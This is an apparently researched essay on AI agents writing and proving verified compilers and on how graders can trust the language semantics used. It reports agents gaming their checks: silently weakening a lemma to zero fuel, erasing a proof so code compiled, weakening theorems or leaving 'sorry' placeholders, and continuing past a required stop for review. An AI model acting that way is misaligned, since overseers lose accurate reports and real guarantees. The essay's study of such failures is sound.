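The CPS proof also covers programs that never end. It shows that if the source program times out with some amount of fuel, the compiled program times out with at least as much. This argument fails for ANF because the compiled code can take fewer steps than the source. For example, the source takes three steps for `f x` (one for the call and two to look up `f` and `x`), while the compiled code takes two.

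When the agent reached this obstacle, it removed the lower bound on the compiled program's fuel from the lemma and then chose zero fuel, without reporting the obstacle. Every program times out with no fuel, so the lemma no longer guaranteed anything about endless runs. The change was noticed only during the proof of the top-level theorem. The agent later explained the obstacle correctly and gave a counterexample, but it couldn't repair the argument.

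The theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate. As with CertiCoq's WebAssembly back end, this matters little for Rocq programs, but a grader of a compiler for ordinary functional programs would also need a guarantee for programs that don't terminate. CakeML handles these with `Tick` instructions. *Compositional Optimizations for CertiCoq*, by Paraskevopoulou, Li and Appel (2021), offers a framework for proving that a pass preserves divergence even when it reduces the number of steps. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, AI agents have since extended the ANF proof to programs that don't terminate and to a richer source language, though with some frustration. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, was considerably more effective at this than Opus 4.6.

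### What the human did, and how much the agent wrote

The proof has four parts, which correspond to the parts of the human proof for CPS:

| Part | CPS, lines | ANF, lines |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| The choice of fresh variable names doesn't matter | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| The executable pass matches its definition by rules | 763 | 864 |
| Theorems about whole programs | 428 | 250 |
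| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts over five days, and the agent ran the Rocq compiler 872 times. On the first day, the agent worked for more than four hours on a single prompt. Many prompts only named the next lemma or told the agent to carry on. Others contained mathematics. In the case for data constructors, for example, two arguments may end up in the same variable, and Paraskevopoulou suggested proving that their values must then be equal. Paraskevopoulou also told the agent at one point that the code had compiled because the agent had erased the proof.

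The agent did worst on the third part of the proof, although it was conceptually the simplest. It copied the CPS file and tried to fix the errors one at a time, which took 132 compilations. Paraskevopoulou then corrected two commands in the last ten lines by hand. An earlier attempt to have the agent complete the abandoned human proof of about 1,200 lines had also stalled.

The months that human experts spent on the CPS proof included inventing the technique, so the comparison with 96 hours favours the agent. Paraskevopoulou supervised between other tasks and didn't log the time. The agent also had a close template and an expert who knew it well, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would do without them.

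The abstract of Paraskevopoulou's later journal version gives about 6,000 lines for the agent's ANF proof, 4,200 for the human CPS proof, and 94.5 hours. The February version already used these lower line counts in places, so the change probably reflects a different way of counting rather than a shorter proof. Either way, the agent's proof is over 40% longer than the human one.

### Moving CompCert to Lean

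The CertiCoq agent could import its semantics, but the agents that ported CompCert 3.17 to Lean had to translate theirs, because Lean cannot read Rocq definitions. One person directed them from 11 August to 24 September 2026. The agents ran in Codex, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 17 September with GPT-6 Astra. The port, CompCert4Lean, covers the same steps as CompCert's theorem, with x86-64 as the target. It consists of 391,963 lines of Lean, translated from 149,038 lines of Rocq.

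Many agents worked at once, so a mistake in a shared definition could have spread into the work of all the others. Wang and colleagues therefore ordered the work so that the agents settled the definitions before they wrote most of the proofs:

| Stage | Dates | Tokens, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and experiments with risky design choices | 11–17 August | 9.1 |
| Translating definitions and theorem statements | 17–20 August | 2.2 |
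| Auditing and repairing them | 20 August–2 September | 49.0 |
| Automatic proof work | 2–21 September | 22.1 |
| Guided work on the remaining proofs | 21–22 September | 0.7 |
| Building a usable compiler | 22–24 September | 0.4 |

The agents had to work around differences between the two provers. For example, CompCert defines the infinite trace of a reactive program as an infinite data structure, which Lean 4.33 doesn't support, so the agents replaced it with a function that gives the event at each position. Lean's own model of floating-point numbers was also unsuitable because it merges all NaNs into one. CompCert keeps their exact bits, which a C program can read from memory.

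The agents then translated the definitions and the exact theorem statements in 166 units and left most of the proofs for later. The first audit found the 1,091 statements that had become `True`. The builds had succeeded partly because the main build file imported none of the translated modules, so building the "whole project" compiled only that file. The person in charge tentatively suggested replacing the empty statements with `sorry`. An agent objected that this would leave the propositions unspecified, and said the workers should restore each statement and omit only its proof.

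Other agents then compared the Lean text with the Rocq source in eleven broad rounds of audit. The number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104 and fell to one. This stage used 59% of all the tokens. The third round found the last problem whose repair had wide consequences, so fewer rounds might have been enough, although nobody could have known that at the time.

### 4,908 obligations and a counterexample

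The audited inventory contained 4,908 proof obligations, of which 170 were already complete. Agents worked on up to four related obligations at a time in separate copies of the project. A script accepted each proof only if the statement was unchanged, the build succeeded and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. When the human stopped the automatic run, 471 obligations remained, and agents finished them in guided sessions.

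Two of the translated definitions and statements turned out to be wrong at this stage, despite the audits. One was a theorem about floating-point formats, each of which has a precision and a maximum exponent. The theorem stated that every number in standard form below 2 to the maximum exponent passes a range check. CompCert's proof assumes that the precision is positive and less than the maximum exponent. In Rocq, this assumption came from the surrounding section of the file. Lean left it out because it didn't appear explicitly in the theorem.

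An agent then proved that the Lean statement was false. Its counterexample was the number 1 = 1 × 2⁰, with a precision of 2 and a maximum exponent of 1. The missing assumption would have excluded that precision and maximum exponent. The number is below 2¹, but it fails the test, which requires its exponent, 0, to be at most 1 − 2 = −1. The agents added the assumption and completed the proof.

The other mistake was in a definition. When the Lean version converted 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer, the result was 0. The error was found because four theorems about conversions were false. A grader can apply the same rule to both cases. An agent that asks to change a frozen definition should first produce a checked counterexample, because a long unsuccessful search for a proof is not evidence that the statement is wrong.

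### The human messages and the token cost

Of the human's 1,071 substantive messages, 951 organized the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical questions, and three gave technical direction. The first of these three was the suggestion about `sorry`, which the agent corrected. The other two concerned the register allocator, and in one the human overruled an agent's plan to keep repairing a prototype.

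The figure of three needs some care because agents did the first classification and one of the project's own members settled the categories. A count of messages also doesn't measure the hours the human spent reading and thinking, or how much an expert's choice of what to review next contributed. The count does support the narrower claim that the human supplied almost none of the proof ideas.

Recorded usage came to 83.5 billion tokens, but about 3,000 of the sessions have no usage record, so the true total is higher. Almost 94% of the input was text the provider had already processed and stored, which usually costs much less than new input. The agents wrote only 288 million tokens. Wang and colleagues give no price.

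### How far the Lean semantics matches CompCert's

The finished theorem relates C to assembly as the Lean files define them. An audit of 75,348 declarations found only Lean's standard axioms. No theorem states that these definitions match CompCert's, and stating one would be hard because the two sets are written in different logics.

The evidence for the match comes from the audits and from testing, including the comparison of single functions described earlier. Comparing intermediate code gives stronger evidence about the compiler itself. For 18,807 programs compiled with optimization, both versions produced identical RTL after each of nine stages.

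None of the tests runs the complete Lean semantics of C or of assembly. If the translation had made one of C's rules too strict, so that correct programs with a certain kind of assignment went wrong under the semantics, the theorem would guarantee nothing about those programs. Every test would still pass, because the compiler would produce the same code. Only the audits protect against such a mistake, and they were incomplete. In the last inventory review, 25 units had no accepted result, and the human waived the planned final checks.

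A grader who wants to use the Lean definitions could run them as an interpreter on a set of C programs and compare the results with those of CompCert's interpreter. A second translation, rdevshp's *c_operational_semantics_lean4*, could also help. It is a separate port of CompCert 3.17's C semantics to Lean, so someone could try to prove the two versions equivalent. Such a proof would not be fully independent evidence, because Codex took part in both translations.

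### The same optimization task in two provers

Wang and colleagues next gave GPT-6 Astra the same task in both provers. It started from a working compiler and had 24 active hours to make the compiled programs faster. It could change the compiler and its proofs, but not the final correctness theorem or its assumptions. Compilation time was also limited.

This is the closest test so far of this kind of grading. People wrote the semantics long before the task existed, the agent cannot weaken the theorem, the kernel checks whether a version is correct, and a benchmark measures how good it is. The Solidus contest is similar but open to anyone, so it doesn't control which model a contestant uses or how long the model works. Here the runs used the same model and the same amount of time but different provers.

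On 29 of CompCert's own test programs, code from the best Lean version took 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert 3.17, and code from the best Rocq version took 2.3% less. On ten inputs from SPEC CPU2026, a commercial benchmark suite, the reductions were 6.9% for Lean and 2.2% for Rocq. With similar token usage, the agent completed 106 Lean variants and 40 Rocq variants with a full build of the compiler and its proofs.

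In Rocq the agent only adjusted existing passes, for example by changing when to copy a small function into its caller. In Lean it also wrote three new passes with proofs. Loop unrolling and path splitting both copy code so that later passes can specialize each copy. One proof covers both and holds whichever copies the compiler makes, so an agent can tune that choice without changing the proof, as with CompCert's validator for register allocation.

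The third pass swaps neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. Suppose the code contains

```
1  t = a * b
2  u = load(p)
```

and another branch jumps straight to instruction 2. If the compiler simply swapped the two, that branch would also run the multiplication and overwrite `t`. The new pass puts the swapped pair in a separate block and leaves the old entry alone. A test might never take that branch with a value in `t` that matters, but the simulation proof has to cover it.

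### What one run in each prover can't show

The 11.7% is relative to the original CompCert, and the Lean version already differed from it when the campaign began. The table gives the savings over all 39 workloads (the 29 programs and the ten SPEC inputs) for Astra and two other models that Wang and colleagues tried. The last column, calculated by dividing the published ratios, compares the final Lean version with the one the agent started from.

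| Model | Rocq, against CompCert 3.17 | Lean, against CompCert 3.17 | Lean, against its own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 1.2% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

All three models still did better in Lean than in Rocq, but only Astra did much better. The measurements are also noisy. All three Lean campaigns began from the same version of the compiler, yet the code it generated measured 1.8% faster than CompCert's in the first set, 3.2% faster in the second and 0.4% slower in the third. This spread is larger than any model's gain in Rocq. For Astra and DeepSeek, some test inputs also differed between the provers.

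Part of Astra's lead may have come from spending more time on compilation. Its final Lean compiler was about 19% slower than the one it started from, while the Rocq compiler became about 5% slower. The Lean compiler takes about twice as long as CompCert.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the Lean result arose because the agent could try more variants there. They add that a single campaign in each prover can't separate this from other causes, such as the model's skill in each language, the libraries, the layout of the code and luck in the search. DeepSeek built 48 variants in Lean and 76 in Rocq, which doesn't fit this explanation well, although the two counts use different definitions. DeepSeek also broke the rules of the experiment by continuing after it came across records of earlier optimization work, although its instructions were to stop for review.

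The agents could see the benchmark programs and tuned the compilers on them, so the savings may be smaller on other code. An inspection of the Astra and DeepSeek versions found no code that recognized a particular benchmark. A convincing comparison would need several runs in each prover, identical inputs, new reference times and a private set of programs. GCC's code took about 20% less time than CompCert's on the 29 test programs, so even the code from Astra's Lean version was slower than GCC's.

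One of DeepSeek's intermediate versions also shows why a grader needs an acceptance corpus. After a change to the code layout, the compiler could no longer compile SQLite, a widely used database, because a validator inside the compiler rejected the result.

### What the existing semantics saved

For the ANF proof, existing definitions supplied the specification, so the agent had to write only the proof and the statements inside it. The weakened lemma caused no lasting harm because the top-level theorem needed the part that the agent had removed. Many of the 1,091 empty statements in CompCert4Lean would probably have been found the same way, since a lemma that states only `True` is useless to a proof that needs it. The audit found them before other agents had built on them. But no later proof depends on the final theorem or checks the semantics it mentions, so these are the parts a grader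 has to read.

In the port, the agents didn't have to decide what C means because the semantics already defined it, but they still had to copy the definitions faithfully. Auditing the copy and its theorem statements took more effort than everything else combined. The optimization campaign in Lean used only about 0.45 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of the port's total, because the definitions and the theorem were already in place. A grader who can accept submissions in Rocq can start from CompCert itself and skip the port. The port makes sense if submissions have to be in Lean, or if Astra's advantage in Lean holds up in further runs.

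Nobody outside the two projects appears to have repeated either result yet. The ANF proof, its history and the CompCert4Lean source are public, so others can recheck the proofs, but others cannot reproduce the agents' work exactly because the models' output varies from run to run.

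## AI agents that wrote the semantics as well

When the agents porting CompCert got a definition wrong, they could compare it with the Rocq original. In several other projects, agents wrote the definitions themselves. A proof then shows only that an AI's compiler agrees with the AI's own definition of the language, and both can contain the same misreading.

### VerifiedJS

In March 2026 Basis, a research institute, had four AI agents work on VerifiedJS, a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly written in Lean. The agents `jsspec` and `wasmspec` handled the semantics of the two languages, `proof` handled the proofs, and `supervisor` checked finished tasks. An agent that got stuck on a proof had to record the goal and its attempts in a shared file and escalate after three failures. After 14 days the project had about 93,000 lines of Lean. The compiler ran, but the agents had not completed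 the proofs.

The *VerifiedJS Agent Dashboard* (2026) reports that on 19 March, when the run was just starting, the compiler could already turn simple arithmetic programs into Wasm that ran in Wasmtime. The project contained 12 `sorry` placeholders at that point.

| Language | Semantics | Interpreter | Proof of the pass that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript source | None | None | |
| Core | Yes | Yes | Placeholder |
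| Flat | Yes | Yes | Placeholder |
| ANF | Yes | Yes | Not done |
| Wasm IR | None | Yes | Placeholder |
| Wasm | Yes | Placeholder | Placeholder |

The only finished proof was for an optimizer on ANF programs, which at that point returned every program unchanged.

JavaScript had no semantics in this design. The compiler first translated the source into a smaller language called Core, and the semantics started there, so no theorem could cover that translation. For example, the JavaScript statement `[a, b] = [b, a]` swaps two variables. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 2, they should end as 2 and 1, but a careless translation to `a = b; b = a` leaves both at 2. The later passes would preserve the behavior of the wrong Core program, and their proofs would succeed. Statements of this kind were still on the list of things to implement.

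An existing semantics would have been of limited help here, because the best-known formal semantics of JavaScript, in Rocq and in K, describe ECMAScript 5. That edition dates from around 2010 and has neither classes nor this kind of assignment, while VerifiedJS's parser targets the 2020 edition. The official test suite, Test262, does cover the newer features.

The agents had less reason to write a new semantics for WebAssembly, which already had formal ones. They probably did so because of the choice of Lean, since WasmCert is in Isabelle and Rocq, and SpecTec's Lean output was still experimental. In March, the interpreter for the new semantics was only a placeholder, so nobody could run the official Wasm tests on it. Those tests found a wrong typing rule in WasmCert after Rocq had accepted the proofs about it, and without them a similar mistake in the agents' rules would have gone unnoticed.

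The compiler's own faults were easier to find, because running a few programs exposed them. It stored JavaScript values as 32-bit pointers, so the number 1.5 became 0. It also compiled programs with functions into code that called helper functions it never generated.

### Axon: proofs for some passes, certificates for others

Axon compiles a small language, similar to early Fortran, to Arm assembly. Rinard supervised Claude Code, which wrote all of Axon in 34 days, including the definitions of both languages. Single prompts produced an intermediate language and its semantics on day 1, the source language on day 4, and the machine model with its code generator on day 7.

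The agent proved the correctness of the two passes that every program needs, one that flattens nested expressions into simple instructions and one that generates assembly. Both are simple, rarely change, and suit a simulation proof with one case per construct. The optimizations are unproved, but each produces a certificate that a verified checker examines. The compiler discards any optimization whose certificate fails, so a well-formed program always compiles, although its code may be slow.

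This arrangement let Axon use an optimization that was wrong in general. An early version of the pass that moves work out of loops assumed that a variable assigned a constant in a loop holds that constant throughout the loop. The assumption fails when the loop assigns the variable two different constants. The checker rejected the certificate for such loops and accepted it for the others.

The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, while all the optimizations take about 1,350 lines. The agent suggested a new rule for choosing which variables stay in registers and implemented it within minutes without changing any proofs. With the rule, some programs ran up to 1.85 times as fast. However, checking makes compilation slow. The slowest of 24 benchmarks took 103 seconds to compile with optimization, against 0.14 seconds for GNU Fortran at `-O2`. The optimized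 Axon programs were on average 2.18 times slower than those compiled by GNU Fortran.

### What the Axon agent did when proofs were hard

When a proof was difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions to the statement, or left part of the proof as `sorry` and argued that this was acceptable. Rinard reports that the agent did this almost only during difficult proofs, and that it handled large code changes well when pushed.

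Sometimes the theorem really was false, and then the repair belonged elsewhere. For example, Axon's integer and boolean variables share the same machine registers under different names. The proof of the code generator needs a write to one named register to leave all the others alone, which fails if two names refer to the same machine register. There are two ways to repair this:

```
assumption:  theorem correct (h : registers_distinct p) : ...
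check:       if registers_distinct p then continue else discard
```

Adding the assumption excludes programs that violate it from the theorem, and the compiler may still produce wrong code for them. The check, which Axon's certificate checker now contains, makes the compiler reject the bad optimization, so the final theorem stays as strong as before. A grader who sees a new hypothesis in a submission should find out whether the compiler tests for it. If the theorem statement is frozen, the submitter has to add a check instead of an assumption, at least for the final theorem.

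Axon had no fixed, externally supplied statement to prove. Its source semantics takes about 200 lines of Lean and its machine model about 500. Rinard scanned both and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. These definitions most need an audit because the proofs cover nearly everything between the two.

### Two errors below the theorem

The proofs exposed obscure bugs, such as a missing case for copying a floating-point variable from the stack to a register. A test exposed a different kind of bug: the register allocator was using x18, a register that macOS reserves on Arm computers. In that test, the compiled program gave a different answer from a reference version of the same program.

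The proof could easily have missed this, because the rule about x18 belongs to the operating system's conventions, while the machine model describes the processor, where x18 is an ordinary register. An official Arm semantics would have missed it for the same reason. Rinard saw no obvious place for the rule in the machine model and had the agent add an explicit check that forbids x16, x17 and x18. A grader could express the rule in the semantics by making the value of x18 undefined after every instruction. A program that kept a variable there would then lose it, and the simulation proof would fail.

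Better machine semantics would have caught the other error, which concerns the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Arm processors round once, at the end. Axon's source semantics and machine model both round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a machine that keeps three decimal digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 shows the difference:

| | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
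| Rounding twice | 1.51 (from 1.5129) | 0 |
| Rounding once | 1.5129 | 0.0029 |

Axon has an optimization that replaces a separate multiplication and addition with one fused multiply-add instruction. The real processor rounds once when it executes this instruction, but the agent's machine model rounds twice, so the change is harmless under the model and the certificate passes. If the model rounded once, either the certificate or the proof of the code generator would fail. Rinard acknowledges the mismatch, which was convenient for the proofs. Numerical programs often tolerate such differences, but a theorem about exact results is false on the real processor.

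Axon also has axioms stating that floating-point operations are identical in the source language and on the machine, and that floating-point addition is commutative. On Arm, the second axiom is false for two NaNs with different bit patterns, though an Axon program may have no way to detect the difference. The marking procedure for proofs would flag both axioms because they are not among Lean's three standard axioms.

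### Specifications that repeat the program

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had agents build an interpreter for RV32I, the basic 32-bit instruction set of the RISC-V processor family. The system received the official manual's text for 47 instructions. Within 30 minutes, and without human help, it produced 1,859 lines of Rocq with proofs, which a tool translated to C++. The same system did not finish in that time with Dafny, whose automatic solver timed out without giving the agent anything useful to work on, whereas Rocq shows the remaining goal when a proof fails.

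It is less clear what the proofs establish. The instruction JALR jumps to an address made from a register and a 12-bit signed offset. Simplified, its implementation and the theorem about its target are:

```
implementation:  new_pc = jalr_target(read_reg(rs1) + sext_from(12, offset))
theorem:         new_pc = jalr_target(read_reg(rs1) + sext_from(12, offset))
```

The helper `sext_from` is supposed to extend the sign of the offset. If it treated the offset as unsigned, it would read −4 as 4,092, which has the same bit pattern, and with 1,000 in the register the jump would go to 5,092 instead of 996. The theorem would still hold because it uses the same helper. Other theorems, which require an even target address and no changes to unrelated registers or memory, would also hold. Only a separate theorem about `sext_from`, or an outside definition of the instruction, could expose the mistake.

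Fang and Xiong correctly argue that an implementation cannot pass verification while violating its specification, but an agent wrote this specification from the same plan as the implementation, so both could contain the same mistake. A model wrote the 265 test cases, all of which passed, and it could have misread the manual in the same way as the agent that wrote the interpreter. Twelve hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs found no crashes or hangs, but a wrong jump might not cause either.

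RISC-V has an official formal model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. In a project to verify a RISC-V virtual machine, the Ethereum Foundation calls this model the ultimate source of truth and describes a tool that translates it to Lean. Sail can also produce Rocq definitions. If the frozen statement used these definitions, it would require each step of the agent's interpreter to match a step of the Sail model, and a wrong `sext_from` would make the proof impossible. The translation from Sail would be part of the trusted base.

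The experiment *evm.asm* is more ambitious, because its agents write assembly for Ethereum's instructions and prove it correct in Lean. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, the developer describes merging the agents' work from a phone, at 200 to 600 commits a day. The developer also reports that the agents notice their own mistakes when proofs get stuck. By one early count, they had proved 15 instructions correct. The theorem for 256-bit addition requires the code to replace the top two numbers on the stack, a and b, with a + b. The theorem is easy to read, but it doesn't cover gas cost, which an Ethereum interpreter must also get right.

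The code does the addition in four 64-bit pieces and detects a carry with SLTU, an instruction that compares two numbers as unsigned. SLT compares them as signed. If the agents' model swapped the two instructions, the proof would fail with SLTU, and the agents would complete it by switching to SLT. On a real processor, adding 1 to 2⁶³ − 1 would then produce a false carry, because the sum is negative when read as a signed number. The result would be 2⁶⁴ + 2⁶³ instead of 2⁶³.

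Nobody has reported this error, but nothing in the project would have ruled it out. The README of *evm.asm* warns that the instruction semantics and the EVM specifications are both "vibe-generated", and that nobody has validated or systematically tested them. Connecting the proofs to the Lean version of the Sail model was planned. Getting stuck in a proof shows an agent that its program and its model disagree, but not which one is wrong.

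### When a new semantics is reasonable

Some languages have no semantics to reuse. Over a weekend, ten agents built Radix, a small language with arrays, functions and manual memory management, in Lean. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in the slides for the talk *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that the project has about 7,400 lines and 52 complete theorems, and that no person wrote any of the code. The specification is the rules of Radix, which number 16 in the slide's heading but 17 in its list. The agents also proved that an interpreter gives a result exactly when the rules allow it, so anyone can test the rules by running programs.

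No outside semantics could have caught a mistake in Radix, because its own rules decide what the language means, so the question is whether its designers want the language those rules define. Each of the five optimizations has a theorem guaranteeing that if a program finishes with some result, the optimized program finishes with the same one. The theorems don't cover programs that fail or run forever. According to the slides, `e * 0` can't be optimized to `0` because `e` might fail, for instance by reading past the end of an array. The displayed theorem would still hold for this optimization, since a program that fails has no result under the rules. For users to be able to rely on the error, the rules would have to define it as a result, as WebAssembly's do with traps.

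The ten agents had roles and were named after well-known researchers. For example, the agent named Xavier Leroy handled verification strategy, and the one named John Regehr handled edge cases. All ten were Claude, so their agreement about a rule is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people would be.

A small semantics also takes much less effort to read. A person could study Axon's 700 lines of definitions in a few days, whereas the agents that ported CompCert used more than half of their tokens to audit the translation. Rinard argues that modelling the whole Arm architecture would have been a large task with little benefit, since the compiler uses only a few instructions. An existing semantics can also be written in the wrong proof assistant or describe the wrong version of the language.

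Agents can write good specifications for small problems. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a Lean benchmark. But a language semantics has many rules, and all of them must be right. If each rule were independently right with probability 0.988, a semantics with 17 rules would be entirely right about 81% of the time, and one with 100 rules only about 30%. These figures only illustrate how the risk grows with size, since rules aren't benchmark problems.

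A grader should therefore accept a new semantics for a new language if it is short enough for a person to read in full, and should have someone other than the submitter read it. For an existing language or processor, a submitter can write a small model of the part the compiler uses if they also prove a theorem connecting it to the official model. For Axon's Arm model, that would take one lemma per instruction, and the lemma for multiply-add would have failed. For a large existing language such as JavaScript, a new semantics is reasonable only if the available ones don't cover the features in the task, and then the official tests have to do most of the checking.

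### Testing a generated semantics

A test is useful here only if its expected result comes from outside the project. The available sources differ a lot between the cases:

| Generated semantics | Outside tests | Outside definition |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | Test262 | ECMAScript 5 only, in Rocq and K |
| WebAssembly | Official core suite | WasmCert, the SpecTec definitions |
| RISC-V | Official architecture tests | Sail model |
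| Arm subset in Axon | The processor itself | Arm's published specification |
| EVM instructions | Official Ethereum tests | KEVM and the other models |
| Axon's source language | The same programs in Fortran | None |
| Radix | None | None |

The semantics has to run before it can be tested. If it is a relation, the submitter should supply an interpreter and prove that the interpreter and the relation agree in both directions, as in Radix. Otherwise the tests check only the interpreter, not the rules. Running the tests may take a fair amount of work. Test262's programs use a small library of assertion functions, so a JavaScript semantics must handle function calls and exceptions before it can run any of them normally. In March, VerifiedJS's Core interpreter still returned "unimplemented" for many constructs.

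The grader should separately count right answers, wrong answers, and programs that the semantics can't handle. An unsupported program limits what a theorem covers, but a wrong answer makes the theorem misleading. The suite also contains programs that should fail, and a semantics that accepts them is wrong even if it gets every valid program right.

As with the K semantics of C, the agents should see only part of the test suite, and the grader should report the score on the rest. The grader can then record which rules the tests used and change the rules one at a time. For example, replacing a signed comparison with an unsigned one should make some test fail. If none fails, a person should check that rule against the official text.

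A finished compiler proof makes further testing more informative. The grader compiles the official test programs, runs them and compares the results with the expected ones. Since the theorem connects the compiled code to the source semantics, a wrong result must come from the source or target semantics, or from something outside the theorem, such as the parser or the operating system's conventions. Such a comparison exposed Axon's use of x18.

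If the official tests are missing or thin, outsiders can search for differences. Paradigm's Spec Hunt does this for an agent-written Solidity semantics. Its software ignores any result an entrant claims, and a filter screens each submission for text meant to manipulate the AI reviewer. According to Paradigm's leaderboard, the top ten entrants made 944 attempts, roughly four for each error they found.

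A grader can also use the contest's rule for duplicates to count distinct errors. Under this rule, two failing programs are one error if a single correction repairs both. For example, *solidity-lean divergence* (Robinson, 2026) submitted a contract that adds small integers inside a private function, but earlier corrections to such additions had already removed the difference.

The grader should freeze the semantics only after new tests stop finding wrong answers, and before any agent starts the compiler proof. If a proof later exposes another mistake in the semantics, an agent other than the prover should correct it, and the correction should include a test that fails under the old rule and passes on a real implementation.
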